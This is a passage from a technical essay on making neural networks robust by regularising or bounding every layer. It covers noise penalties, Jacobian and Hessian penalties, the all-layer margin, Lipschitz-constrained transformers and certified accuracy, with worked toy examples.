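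The derivation assumes that the function has second derivatives, which rules out the corners of the rectifier. It also assumes that the noise values are independent, normally distributed, and small enough for the higher-order terms to be negligible. The 2021 version further assumed that the derivatives with respect to different inputs are independent, but the 2022 version shows that this is unnecessary. The assumption that the noise is small is the most doubtful in practice, because a 5% disturbance that grows from layer to layer may no longer be small when it reaches the upper layers.

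A low average over directions also doesn't guarantee a low Lipschitz constant, which depends on the worst direction. Suppose a layer with 1,024 inputs stretches one direction by 3 and multiplies all the others by ½. It multiplies the squared length of a random perturbation by 0.26 on average, but that of the worst perturbation by 9. Hua and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that adversarial directions are rare in real data and that training on them hurts accuracy on clean inputs, so random noise suits their purpose better.

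It is less obvious why the penalty is necessary at all. A simpler method would add the noise and train on the correct label as usual. For a squared-error loss, Chris Bishop showed in 1995 that this amounts to

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big]\approx(f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\Big[\|J\|^2+(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H\Big].$$

The trace is now multiplied by the model's error, so the added part can be negative. In the earlier example of f(x) = x² at x = 3, if the correct answer is 30, the model is 21 too low and the trace is 2, so the bracket equals 36 − 42 = −6. Noise lowers the expected loss, and training can lower it further by making the function more curved. LNSR compares the noisy output with the clean one, which in effect replaces y with f(x). The product of the error and the trace then vanishes, leaving only squares, so roughness can't lower the penalty. LNSR also needs no labels and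 works with any loss. In Hua and colleagues' experiments, plain noise brought little or no gain over ordinary fine-tuning, and LNSR did better on all four tasks.

Plain noise still regularises a network, but unevenly. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) shows that adding normally distributed noise inside a network penalises high-frequency content, the parts of a function that change rapidly with the input. The effect is strongest in the layers near the output. This makes sense because noise added at any layer passes through all the later ones, so the last layers receive the most. With an explicit penalty at each layer, a researcher can choose how strongly to regularise each one.

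### JacHess

Jukić and Šnajder choose that balance in JacHess, which drops the noise and penalises the derivatives themselves. Earlier methods of this kind penalised the derivatives of the network's final output. JacHess penalises those of every layer's representation with respect to the input embeddings:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\lambda_1^{(k)}\,\|J^{(k)}\|_F+\lambda_2^{(k)}\sum_{d\in D^{(k)}}\|H_d^{(k)}\|_F\Big).$$

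J^{(k)} describes how layer k's representation responds to the embeddings, and H_d^{(k)} is the Hessian of the d-th number in that representation. Because J^{(k)} covers every layer from the embeddings up to layer k, JacHess, like LNSR, measures how a disturbance at the input affects each layer's representation. In the network with weights a and b, the two Jacobians are a and ab. With λ₁ set to 1 for both layers, the slope penalty is 6 when a = 4 and b = ½, but 2.5 when a = ½ and b = 4.

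These matrices are far too big to write out. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so the Jacobian from one token's embedding to one token's representation has nearly 17 million entries. Jukić and Šnajder use an estimator by Michael Hutchinson from 1989. It draws a random vector v, multiplies the layer's output by v to get a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the embeddings. One backward pass gives vᵀJ without ever forming J, and on average the squared length of vᵀJ equals the squared Frobenius norm:

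$$\mathbb E\,\|v^\top J\|^2=\|J\|_F^2.$$

The Jacobian from the first section, with rows (2, 0) and (3, 1), has a squared Frobenius norm of 14. The vector v = (1, 1) gives vᵀJ = (5, 1), with squared length 26, and v = (1, −1) gives (−1, −1), with squared length 2. The average of these squared lengths is also 14. JacHess draws the entries of v from a normal distribution instead of using 1 and −1, but the principle is the same.

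The Hessian takes more computation because every number in a representation has its own, and estimating the norm of each one requires differentiating twice. JacHess therefore samples a few numbers at random in each layer. Accuracy was best with 10 or 20 sampled numbers, depending on the model, and fell with 50, which Jukić and Šnajder attribute to excessive smoothing. However, the formula sums over the sampled numbers rather than averaging, so going from 10 to 50 also makes the curvature penalty about five times stronger, which alone could explain the drop.

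The choice of layer weights λ mattered. Before fine-tuning, Jukić and Šnajder measure the Jacobian norm of each layer in the pre-trained model. They then give larger weights to smoother layers, those with smaller norms, using the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. If three layers had norms of 1, 2 and 3, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In an earlier version of their paper, Jukić and Šnajder explain that this keeps the pattern of smoothness the model acquired in pre-training, so that fine-tuning doesn't dilute what it has learned.

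Penalising the smoother layers more heavily is the opposite of what the noise measurements in BERT seem to suggest. If the trouble lies in the layers that amplify noise, those layers should get the heaviest penalty. Jukić and Šnajder tried that, and on all five of their models it did worse than penalising only the final output. Equal weights on all layers did better than the output-only penalty, and larger weights on the smoother layers did better still. Their results therefore support penalising every layer, but not the idea that a good model has equally smooth layers. They also fit the suspicion that fine-tuning penalties work partly by keeping a pre-trained model from drifting.

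JacHess can also use unlabelled text because its penalty needs no labels. Training then alternates between lowering the ordinary loss on labelled examples and lowering the penalty alone on unlabelled ones. Most of the benefit came from the first 1,000 unlabelled texts. Training takes 3.2 times as long if the unlabelled set is as large as the labelled one, but about 1.2 times as long if it is a tenth of the size, as in most of the experiments.

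Rescaling a network's weights can shrink a penalty on hidden representations without making the network more robust, and Miyato and colleagues' penalty on embeddings has a similar loophole. With a = 0.02 and b = 100, the two-weight network still computes y = 2x, but a perturbation of 0.1 now moves the hidden number h by only 0.002. The hidden-layer penalty almost vanishes, although the output is as sensitive as before. BERT limits this because each layer normalises its output to a standard size.

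### The all-layer margin

The case for LNSR and JacHess rests on measurements and a loose link between smoothness and accuracy. The strongest theoretical argument for regularising every layer comes from research on generalisation, which studies how well accuracy on training examples carries over to new ones.

A classifier gives each label a score, and its output margin on an example is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. If a single-layer classifier's margins on the training examples are large after dividing by the size of its weights, it is guaranteed to make few errors on new examples. Deep networks are harder because it isn't clear what to divide by. Many known bounds use a quantity that can grow like the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, that product is 1,024.

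Hidden layers seemed to hold some information about generalisation that the output margin lacked. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) used margins at hidden layers as well as at the output to predict the gap between training and test accuracy. Its predictions were much better than those from the output margin divided by a product-like measure of complexity. The paper did not establish which theoretical property of hidden layers was responsible, or whether margins across layers could lead to better bounds.

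Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, answered the question about bounds by perturbing all the layers at once. Given perturbations δ₁, …, δₖ, one for each layer, they define the perturbed network step by step:

$$h_1=f_1(x)+\delta_1\|x\|,\qquad h_i=f_i(h_{i-1})+\delta_i\|h_{i-1}\|.$$

Each layer works on the output of the already perturbed layer before it and then receives a perturbation of its own. Multiplying δᵢ by the length of the layer's input makes the perturbation relative to the size of the signal. The network's output is hₖ, and the all-layer margin is the smallest combined perturbation that produces a wrong label:

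$$m_F(x,y)=\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}\quad\text{such that the label of } h_k \text{ is not } y.$$

If the network already gets the example wrong, the margin is zero.

In the two-weight network, let x = 1 and let the classification be correct whenever the output is positive. The perturbed output is (a + δ₁)(b + δ₂), which is zero when either factor is zero. The smallest perturbation that flips the label therefore cancels the smaller weight, so the all-layer margin equals the smaller of a and b.

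| Weights | Output | All-layer margin | (a + b) ÷ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 4, b = ½ | 2 | 0.5 | 9 |
| a = ½, b = 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 9 |
| a = b = 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |

All three networks compute the same function, so no test that looks only at inputs and outputs can tell them apart. The all-layer margin favours the balanced one. The last column is a simple version of the quantity that matters in Wei and Ma's theorem. With high probability, every network that labels all n training examples correctly satisfies

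$$\text{test error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_F(x_j,y_j)^2}}\;\log^2 n,$$

plus a small term that shrinks roughly like 1/n. Cᵢ is the complexity of layer i, a measure of how many meaningfully different functions the layer could compute, and it grows with the size of the layer's weights. The complexities add, where earlier bounds multiplied.

Depth can still matter through the margin. Wei and Ma prove a lower bound on the margin for networks with smooth nonlinear functions. For each layer, this bound depends mainly on the length of the signal entering the layer, times the stretch from that layer to the output, divided by the output margin. A network that doubled every disturbance at each of twenty layers would have a tiny all-layer margin, and the exponential dependence on depth would return. The theorem is therefore an improvement only if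 real networks don't amplify disturbances like this on their training data. Wei and Ma cite earlier measurements suggesting that they don't, but BERT's erratic upper layers are a reason for caution with language models.

The bound is also far too loose to predict an error rate. With 50,000 training images, √n is 224 and log² n is 117. Even without the constants that ≲ hides, the sum of the complexities divided by a typical margin would have to be below about 2 for the bound to fall under 100%. The toy network with balanced weights is already at that limit. The theorem is best read as a guide to which quantity to enlarge.

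### Why the proof needs perturbations at every layer

The complexities add because a small change to one layer changes the all-layer margin only slightly. Wei and Ma prove this by comparing a network F with a network F̂ whose layers f̂ᵢ differ slightly from the layers fᵢ of F.

Let δ* be the smallest set of perturbations that makes F give a wrong label, and let h* stand for the hidden representations that result. At each layer, F̂ would compute something slightly different from F. Since the definition allows a perturbation at every layer, that difference can simply go into the perturbation:

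$$\hat\delta_i=\delta_i^*+\frac{f_i(h_{i-1}^*)-\hat f_i(h_{i-1}^*)}{\|h_{i-1}^*\|}.$$

With these perturbations, F̂ produces the same h₁* as F, and therefore the same h₂*, and so on up to the output. So F̂ gives the wrong label too. The extra perturbation at layer i is no larger than ‖fᵢ − f̂ᵢ‖, the greatest difference between the two layers' outputs relative to the length of their input. The same argument works with F and F̂ exchanged, so

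$$|m_F(x,y)-m_{\hat F}(x,y)|\le\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\|f_i-\hat f_i\|^2}.$$

In the toy network with a = 4, raising b from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the all-layer margin by 0.1. It changes the output by 0.4, because the first layer multiplies the effect by 4.

The argument fails if the margin allows perturbations only at the input. Cancelling a difference that arose at the fifth layer would then require a change to x that passes through the first four layers. Those layers might shrink it so much that the change to x would have to be enormous, or no change to x might work. A slight adjustment to one layer could then change the margin a lot, and a bound on that change would have to include the stretching of the other layers, which is where the product comes from.

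Wei and Ma bound the number of networks needed to have one close to every possible network. For each layer, they choose a tolerance εᵢ and a list of functions such that everything the layer can compute lies within εᵢ of something on the list. The logarithm of the list's length is at most Cᵢ²/εᵢ², where Cᵢ is the layer's complexity. Combining the lists multiplies their lengths, so the logarithms add up to at most ΣCᵢ²/εᵢ². Choosing the tolerances to minimise this sum, subject to Σεᵢ² = ε², gives (ΣCᵢ)²/ε². For example, if two layers have complexities 1 and 3 and ε = 1, the best split gives the first layer a quarter of ε² and the second three quarters, and the total is 4 + 12 = 16 = (1 + 3)².

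### Ordinary errors and adversarial errors

The theorem limits the errors a network makes on new, unaltered examples, and does not cover examples altered by an attacker. It therefore does not show that a large all-layer margin on clean training data defends a network against attacks.

Wei and Ma prove a separate bound for adversarial error. They define the adversarial all-layer margin as the smallest all-layer margin over every input x′ that an attacker could substitute for x:

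$$m_F^{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\min_{x'\in\mathcal B(x)}m_F(x',y).$$

The proof then goes through almost unchanged. The resulting theorem puts an upper bound on the share of new examples on which some allowed attack succeeds, using the worst stretch anywhere in the allowed set around each training example. The main form assumes that the network withstands every allowed attack on every training example. A more general form in the appendix drops this assumption and adds one and a half times the robust training error to the bound. Both forms describe how far robustness on training examples carries over to new ones. Adversarial training still has to make the network withstand attacks on the training examples.

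The definition does, however, give a lower bound on the size of a successful attack. Replacing x with x′ changes the first layer's output by f₁(x′) − f₁(x), and a perturbation δ₁ could cause the same change. So if the first layer has Lipschitz constant K₁, no input change shorter than m_F‖x‖/K₁ can flip the label. For the balanced toy network this bound is 1.41/1.41 = 1, exactly the distance from x = 1 to zero, where the label flips. For a = 4 and b = ½ it is 0.125, which is valid but far below the true distance. The guarantee is hard to use on a real network because, according to Wei and Ma, the all-layer margin is probably difficult to compute exactly.

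*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) uses the all-layer margin to build generalisation bounds for a form of self-training. It also uses a variant of the margin that measures robustness to a chosen set of input transformations.

### All-layer margin optimisation

Since nobody can maximise the all-layer margin directly, Wei and Ma replace it with a search for perturbations that raise the loss without being long:

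$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_\delta\;\ell\big(F_\theta(x,\delta),y\big)-\lambda\|\delta\|^2\Big].$$

If a short perturbation can produce a large loss, the margin is probably small, so training against such perturbations should enlarge it. The algorithm, all-layer margin optimisation (AMO), handles each batch of examples as follows:

1. It sets the perturbations of all layers to zero for every example.
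2. It runs the network, adding δⱼ times the length of layer j's output to that output before passing it on.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all the perturbations in one backward pass, and updates them by δ ← (1 − ηλ)δ + η∇ℓ, where η is the step size.
4. After t such updates, it runs the network again with the final perturbations and adjusts the weights to lower the resulting loss.

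LNSR perturbs the embeddings and measures the change at every layer, while AMO perturbs every layer and measures only the loss at the output. AMO compares that output with the correct label, as Mądry and colleagues do, rather than with the network's own unperturbed output.

For ordinary training, Wei and Ma used t = 1 and η = 0.01, which makes a training step take about twice as much computation as usual. They report that more updates made little difference. With a single update that starts from zero, the factor (1 − ηλ) multiplies zero, so the limit on the perturbation's length has no effect and the perturbation is 0.01 times the gradient. Examples that the network already classifies confidently have small gradients, so this method hardly perturbs them, whereas SMART pushes every example to nearly the full allowed distance.

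The algorithm departs from the theory in another way that Wei and Ma mention only in a footnote. The margin's definition multiplies δᵢ by the length of the layer's input, but AMO multiplies it by the length of the layer's output. With AMO, the toy network's perturbed output is ab(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂), so a perturbation of −1 at either layer brings it to zero, whatever a and b are. AMO's perturbation therefore doesn't distinguish the three networks in the table, which the theorem ranks very differently. This means AMO's good results support perturbing every layer more than they support the theorem.

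Those results include lower error on CIFAR images than either ordinary training or dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training. Wei and Ma take the comparison with dropout as a sign that worst-case perturbations of the hidden layers help more than random ones. Hua and colleagues prefer random noise, but they apply it to the embeddings of language models, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

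Wei and Ma also combine AMO with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training by searching for harmful changes to the image and harmful perturbations of the hidden layers at the same time. The search takes ten steps and can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. After each step, the algorithm shrinks the hidden perturbations to 92% of their length, so the limit on their size takes effect, unlike in ordinary AMO.

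## The case for bounding every layer's weights

LNSR, JacHess and all-layer margin optimisation make a network smoother around its training examples, and adversarial training protects it against the perturbations found during training. None of these methods guarantees how the network will behave on a new input or under a stronger attack. Other researchers limit the weights of every layer, which guarantees by construction that the trained network cannot magnify any change to its input by more than a known factor.

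*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to obtain such a guarantee. Formal verification tries to prove, for one input at a time, that no perturbation of a given size changes the answer. This problem is NP-complete for rectifier networks, so the computation can become infeasible as the network grows. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, so its guarantee is only probabilistic, and higher confidence requires more copies. If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, one ordinary forward pass is enough to obtain the guarantee for an input.

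### The product of the layers' constants

The known factor is the product of the layers' constants, because a perturbation of length 1 leaves the first layer with a length of at most K₁, the second with at most K₁K₂, and so on to the output:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{k=1}^{L}\mathrm{Lip}(f_k).$$

In a deep network, small changes in each layer's constant can change this product greatly. With 24 layers, the depth of BERT-large, a constant of 1.1 per layer gives a bound of 1.1²⁴, or about 9.9. A constant of 0.95 gives about 0.29, roughly 34 times smaller.

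The product alone is a poor argument for regularising every layer, though. Halving the first layer's constant halves the bound, and so does reducing each of the 24 layers' constants by about 3%, since 0.971²⁴ is roughly one half. A designer who cared only about the bound could regularise just the first layer.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

Let M be the classifier's output margin, measured here from the winning label instead of the correct one, and K a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. If the input moves by δ, the list changes by a vector no longer than K‖δ‖. The margin changes by the winner's entry in that vector minus the runner-up's, which is the dot product of the vector with one that has a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere. That second vector has length √2, so the margin can fall by at most √2·K‖δ‖. The same holds for every other rival label. The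 answer therefore cannot change while ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius

$$r=\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

If the top two scores are 5 and 2, and each of the network's 24 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1.1, the margin is 3 and the radius is 3/(1.414 × 9.85), or about 0.215. No perturbation shorter than that can change the label, whichever attack produced it. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, so a confidently wrong answer gets one too.

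The formula also shows why shrinking the first layer's weights achieves little. In a ReLU network without biases, halving those weights halves both K and every score, so the margin also halves and the radius doesn't change. Shrinking every layer's weights by 3% leaves the radius unchanged too. A larger radius needs a larger margin for the same bound, or a bound closer to the network's true Lipschitz constant.

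The second route gives a better reason to constrain every layer. The product can be far above the true constant, because the direction one layer stretches most may differ from the one the next layer stretches most. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that the bound can be tight when all the weight matrices are orthogonal or nearly so. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so later layers have no stretching to undo.

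A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues measured the margin of ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 picture. The margin was 10.2 at the picture and fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. On the same picture, a network with constant 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

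Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy (*LiST*, 2026), and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the true figure lies between them.

### Spectral penalties and Parseval networks

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added a penalty on the spectral norm σ of every weight matrix to the training loss:

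$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sigma(W_k)^2.$$

Weight decay, the usual penalty on weights, shrinks a matrix in all directions. The spectral penalty shrinks only the direction that the matrix stretches most, so the layer can keep more information about its input.

Computing σ exactly at every training step would take too long, so they estimate it by power iteration. The method starts from a random vector v and repeatedly computes u = Wv, then v = Wᵀu. The ratio ‖v‖/‖u‖ approaches σ (the paper prints this ratio upside down). For the matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second, starting from v = (1, 1) gives an estimate of 2.96 after one round and 3.00 after two. One round per training step was enough in their experiments, because each step starts from the previous step's vector.

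The experiments measured ordinary accuracy and included no attacks. With very large training batches, the penalty gave the best test accuracy on all four combinations of network and dataset. With small batches, it had the highest accuracy on two, and weight decay was slightly ahead on the other two.

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, aimed directly at adversarial examples. If the loss has Lipschitz constant c with respect to the scores, then an attacker with budget ε can raise the average loss by at most cKε. For the usual classification loss c is at most √2, so with K = 1 and ε = 0.14 the rise is at most 0.2. They therefore tried to hold every hidden layer's constant at 1 or below. After each ordinary update, their method nudges the weights towards orthogonality:

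$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W.$$

This changes each singular value s to (1 + β)s − βs³, which leaves s = 1 unchanged. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.94 after one step and 0.995 after two.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, need separate treatment. If both parts have constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, so the bound for 24 such blocks can reach nearly 17 million. Parseval networks use a weighted average instead of a sum, which keeps the constant at 1.

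On CIFAR and on photographs of house numbers, Parseval networks matched the best accuracy of the time on clean images and resisted attacks better than ordinary networks. Combining them with adversarial training gave more robustness than either method alone. But the single correction step after each update only brings the weights close to orthogonal, so the method encourages a small Lipschitz constant without guaranteeing one.

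### Holding weights to a limit during training

A guarantee needs a limit on the weights that holds at the end of training, even if breaking it would lower the loss. One method stores an unrestricted matrix and passes it through a function whose output always obeys the limit. Spectral normalisation, for example, divides the matrix by its spectral norm. Another method changes the optimiser. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and multiplies them by small rotations, which keeps them orthogonal apart from rounding errors. A correction after each pass through the data removes those errors.

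*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of pulling weights back within a limit after an update. The methods differ in what they do to the smaller singular values. The table shows the result of applying each method once to a matrix with singular values 4, 3 and 0.5, when the limit is 1.

| Method | Singular values afterwards | Within the limit |
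|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.75, 0.125 | yes |
| Projection to an orthogonal matrix | 1, 1, 1 | yes |
| Spectral hammer (resets only the largest) | 3, 1, 0.5 | no |
| Exact cap | 1, 1, 0.5 | yes |

The exact cap changes the matrix least among the methods that obey the limit, but it requires a slow decomposition. Newhouse and colleagues approximate the cap with polynomials such as W − αWWᵀW, which act on each singular value separately and need only matrix multiplications. They call this a spectral soft cap.

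Muon, a recent optimiser, makes updates whose spectral norm never exceeds the learning rate η, so even plain weight decay of strength λ limits the spectral norm of the weights. Each step multiplies the norm by 1 − λη and adds at most η, so the norm settles at or below 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1. In 2,400 small training runs, Muon reached lower loss at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, the standard optimiser.

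One robustness test compared two small CIFAR-10 networks that both scored about 45% on clean images. The network with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger than the one with a bound of 7,619. However, neither is a good classifier at 45%, and the two were also trained with different optimisers.

### Why standard attention has no finite constant

In a transformer, attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. The weights come from a softmax of the dot products between tokens. Luo and colleagues put the softmax's Lipschitz constant at ½, so the softmax doesn't amplify changes in its input. Attention as a whole can, because its input appears in both the weights and the vectors they multiply.

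Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the result has no finite constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the simplest case each of N tokens is a single number, and token i weights token j in proportion to exp(a·xᵢxⱼ). If xᵢ is zero, all its weights are equal and its output is the plain average. The derivative of that output with respect to xᵢ is

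$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N.$$

With a = 1 and tokens 0, 10 and −10, the variance is 66.7, so the derivative is about 67. With tokens 0, 100 and −100, the derivative is about 6,667. Spreading the other tokens further apart raises it without limit.

The Lipschitz constant is finite on bounded inputs, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the text. Layer normalisation limits the size of those inputs by rescaling each token's vector to a standard size, but it can amplify small changes without limit as the spread of a token's numbers approaches zero.

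Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance, so a token's attention weight falls steeply with its distance from the query. Queries and keys must share the same projection matrix, or the Lipschitz constant is again infinite. The bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N·log N, so a text a hundred times longer can have a bound about twenty times larger.

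Newhouse and colleagues keep the dot product but divide it by d, the number of entries in each vector, instead of the usual √d. Two perfectly aligned vectors with entries of typical size 1 have a dot product of d, so the scores stay at or below 1. Attention then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, provided its inputs stay at that size. Newhouse and colleagues also drop layer normalisation and replace each residual sum with a weighted average, as Parseval networks do.

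### What Lipschitz transformers have achieved

Newhouse and colleagues first trained a small transformer on Shakespeare. With a bound below 2, it predicted 60% of the next characters correctly and reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline that may not have been well tuned. They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on web text to predict the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

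| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound of the network | Training tokens (billions) | Next tokens predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (tuned baseline) | none | 0.7 | 39.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 | 36.5 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 | 39.5 |

Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant to 10 cuts accuracy nearly in half. Matching the baseline takes four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. That bound is useless as a guarantee because, with a margin of 10, the certified radius would be about 10⁻²⁶³, far smaller than the network's rounding errors.

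The network behaves much better than its bound suggests. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline, and it trained stably without layer normalisation. Limiting the weights can therefore help training even when the bound is too loose to certify robustness.

It is possible that a transformer with a small constant simply cannot represent the functions that language requires. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, address part of this question. Their attention layer updates a token x, the query, using the other tokens yⱼ, the context:

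$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\sum_j p_j\,Ay_j,\qquad p_j\propto e^{\langle x,\,Ay_j\rangle}.$$

This is one step of gradient descent on a convex function of x. If the function's curvature is at most β, a step of size up to 2/β never moves two points further apart. For βx²/2, for instance, the step multiplies x by 1 − ηβ, which lies between −1 and 1 exactly when η is between 0 and 2/β. Here β is at most the largest squared length of Ayⱼ. As long as η is between 0 and 2/β, the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to the query.

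Furuya and colleagues prove that stacks of such layers, alternating with similar feed-forward layers, can approximate as closely as desired any function that outputs a single number and has constant 1 in the query and some finite constant in the context. The result holds on bounded inputs and for any number of tokens. The proof does not establish how large the network must be or whether training would find it. The guarantee is also weaker for the context, where the constant can exceed 1, and an attacker usually writes much of a language model's context.

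Even with a good constant for the embeddings, swapping one word for another would still move the input a long way. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method for text classifiers that measures distance in edits instead, so its certificate covers up to a certain number of edits to the text.

### Certified accuracy on images

Certificates work far better for images. Results usually use a radius of 36/255, which is the maximum Euclidean length of the whole change when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each by about 0.65 of a brightness level. Mądry and colleagues' limit of 8 levels per number allows a total length of up to 1.74, so certified accuracy is not comparable with the leaderboard figures for accuracy under attack.

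LipNeXt mixes neighbouring parts of an image without attention. It shifts some of the numbers one position sideways or up and down, which leaves lengths unchanged.

| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Radius | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021), 21 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 74.6 | 36/255 | 61.4 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 36/255 | 73.2 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 36/255 | 81.7 |
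| LipNeXt, 2 billion | ImageNet | 57.0 | 36/255 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for the larger radius | ImageNet | 41.0 | 1 | 22.4 |

Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. The best CIFAR-10 network certifies 68.6% of images at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

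A certificate can also be wrong because of how it is computed. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes the Lipschitz bound K too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that one widely used implementation certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than that percentage allows.

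### The price in accuracy

The usual objection to these guarantees is that they reduce accuracy too much. The 10-Lipschitz language model is unusable, and the best certified network on ImageNet labels barely more than half of clean images correctly. Even on CIFAR-10, its 92.7% accuracy is well below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison.

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from choosing to train for more robustness. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) trains networks that label every pixel of an image, and sets the balance between accuracy and robustness with a temperature, a number that rescales the scores inside the loss. The two large LipNeXt models show the same trade-off on ImageNet, where training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowers clean accuracy from 57% to 41%.

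A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not by itself rule out complex functions. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 on a bounded set. The question remains open for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many labels needs.

A more ambitious reply is that the networks have been too small. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 what they call a universal law of robustness, and Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, restates and extends it. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples with d numbers each, and fits them so closely that its error is ε below the noise in the labels. Up to logarithms and constants, its Lipschitz constant K must then satisfy

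$$K\gtrsim\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The proof starts from Bubeck and Sellke's assumption about the data, under which a fixed function with constant K rarely differs from its average by much more than K/√d on a random input. To fit the noise, the function's values must correlate with the random errors in the labels, and for any one fixed function the probability of this is roughly exp(−ndε²/K²). A network with p parameters can represent about eᵖ meaningfully different functions, again up to logarithms. One of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least ndε²/K², and rearranging gives the law.

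Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, these figures are 50,000 and 154 million. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 models have 64 to 512 million parameters, so some are below the second figure and some above it. ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images at the usual resolution, would need about 190 billion parameters for a smooth fit, nearly a hundred times as many as the largest LipNeXt has. These estimates are rough, because the law omits constants and real images vary in fewer directions than they have pixels, but they are consistent with how certified networks improve with size. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, and doubling it from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain.

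The law covers only networks that fit noise in their labels, and it depends on how the data are distributed. Peter shows that the same rate holds for data with heavier tails if the network's complexity, roughly its parameter count times a logarithm, is at most 61 times the number of examples. Above that limit, the guaranteed minimum for K can fall faster, and for some data a K near 1 may need only about n√d parameters instead of nd.

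Having enough parameters also does not guarantee that a network is smooth. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues showing that one simplified kind of network becomes robust once it has about nd parameters, while another, which trains only its last layer on top of random features, stays fragile however large it grows. Because the law limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, it gives no reason to prefer capping each layer over smoothing the response from input to output.

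## Whether smoothness from input to output already controls the layers between

The chain rule shows that a smooth response from input to output doesn't force every layer in between to be smooth. If it did, the two schools would have little to argue about.

### What the chain rule leaves free

Write Jₖ for the Jacobian of layer k at the representation it receives. The Jacobian of the whole network is then the product

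$$J_f(x)=J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_1.$$

An input-to-output penalty reduces this product but doesn't limit any single factor. One layer can greatly amplify a disturbance as long as other layers shrink it.

A network with two weights, 0.1 and then 10, computes y = x. Input noise of 0.1 becomes 0.01 at the hidden value and 0.1 at the output. Noise of 0.1 added to the hidden value passes only through the second weight, so it changes the output by 1.0.

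Part of this fragility comes from measuring the noise in absolute terms. At x = 1 the hidden number is only 0.1, so the noise is as large as the signal. Noise equal to 10% of the signal would change the output by 10% wherever it entered. The network is still fragile under Wei and Ma's all-layer margin, which measures a perturbation relative to the layer's input instead of its output.

Units don't explain the next example, a network with two numbers in each layer:

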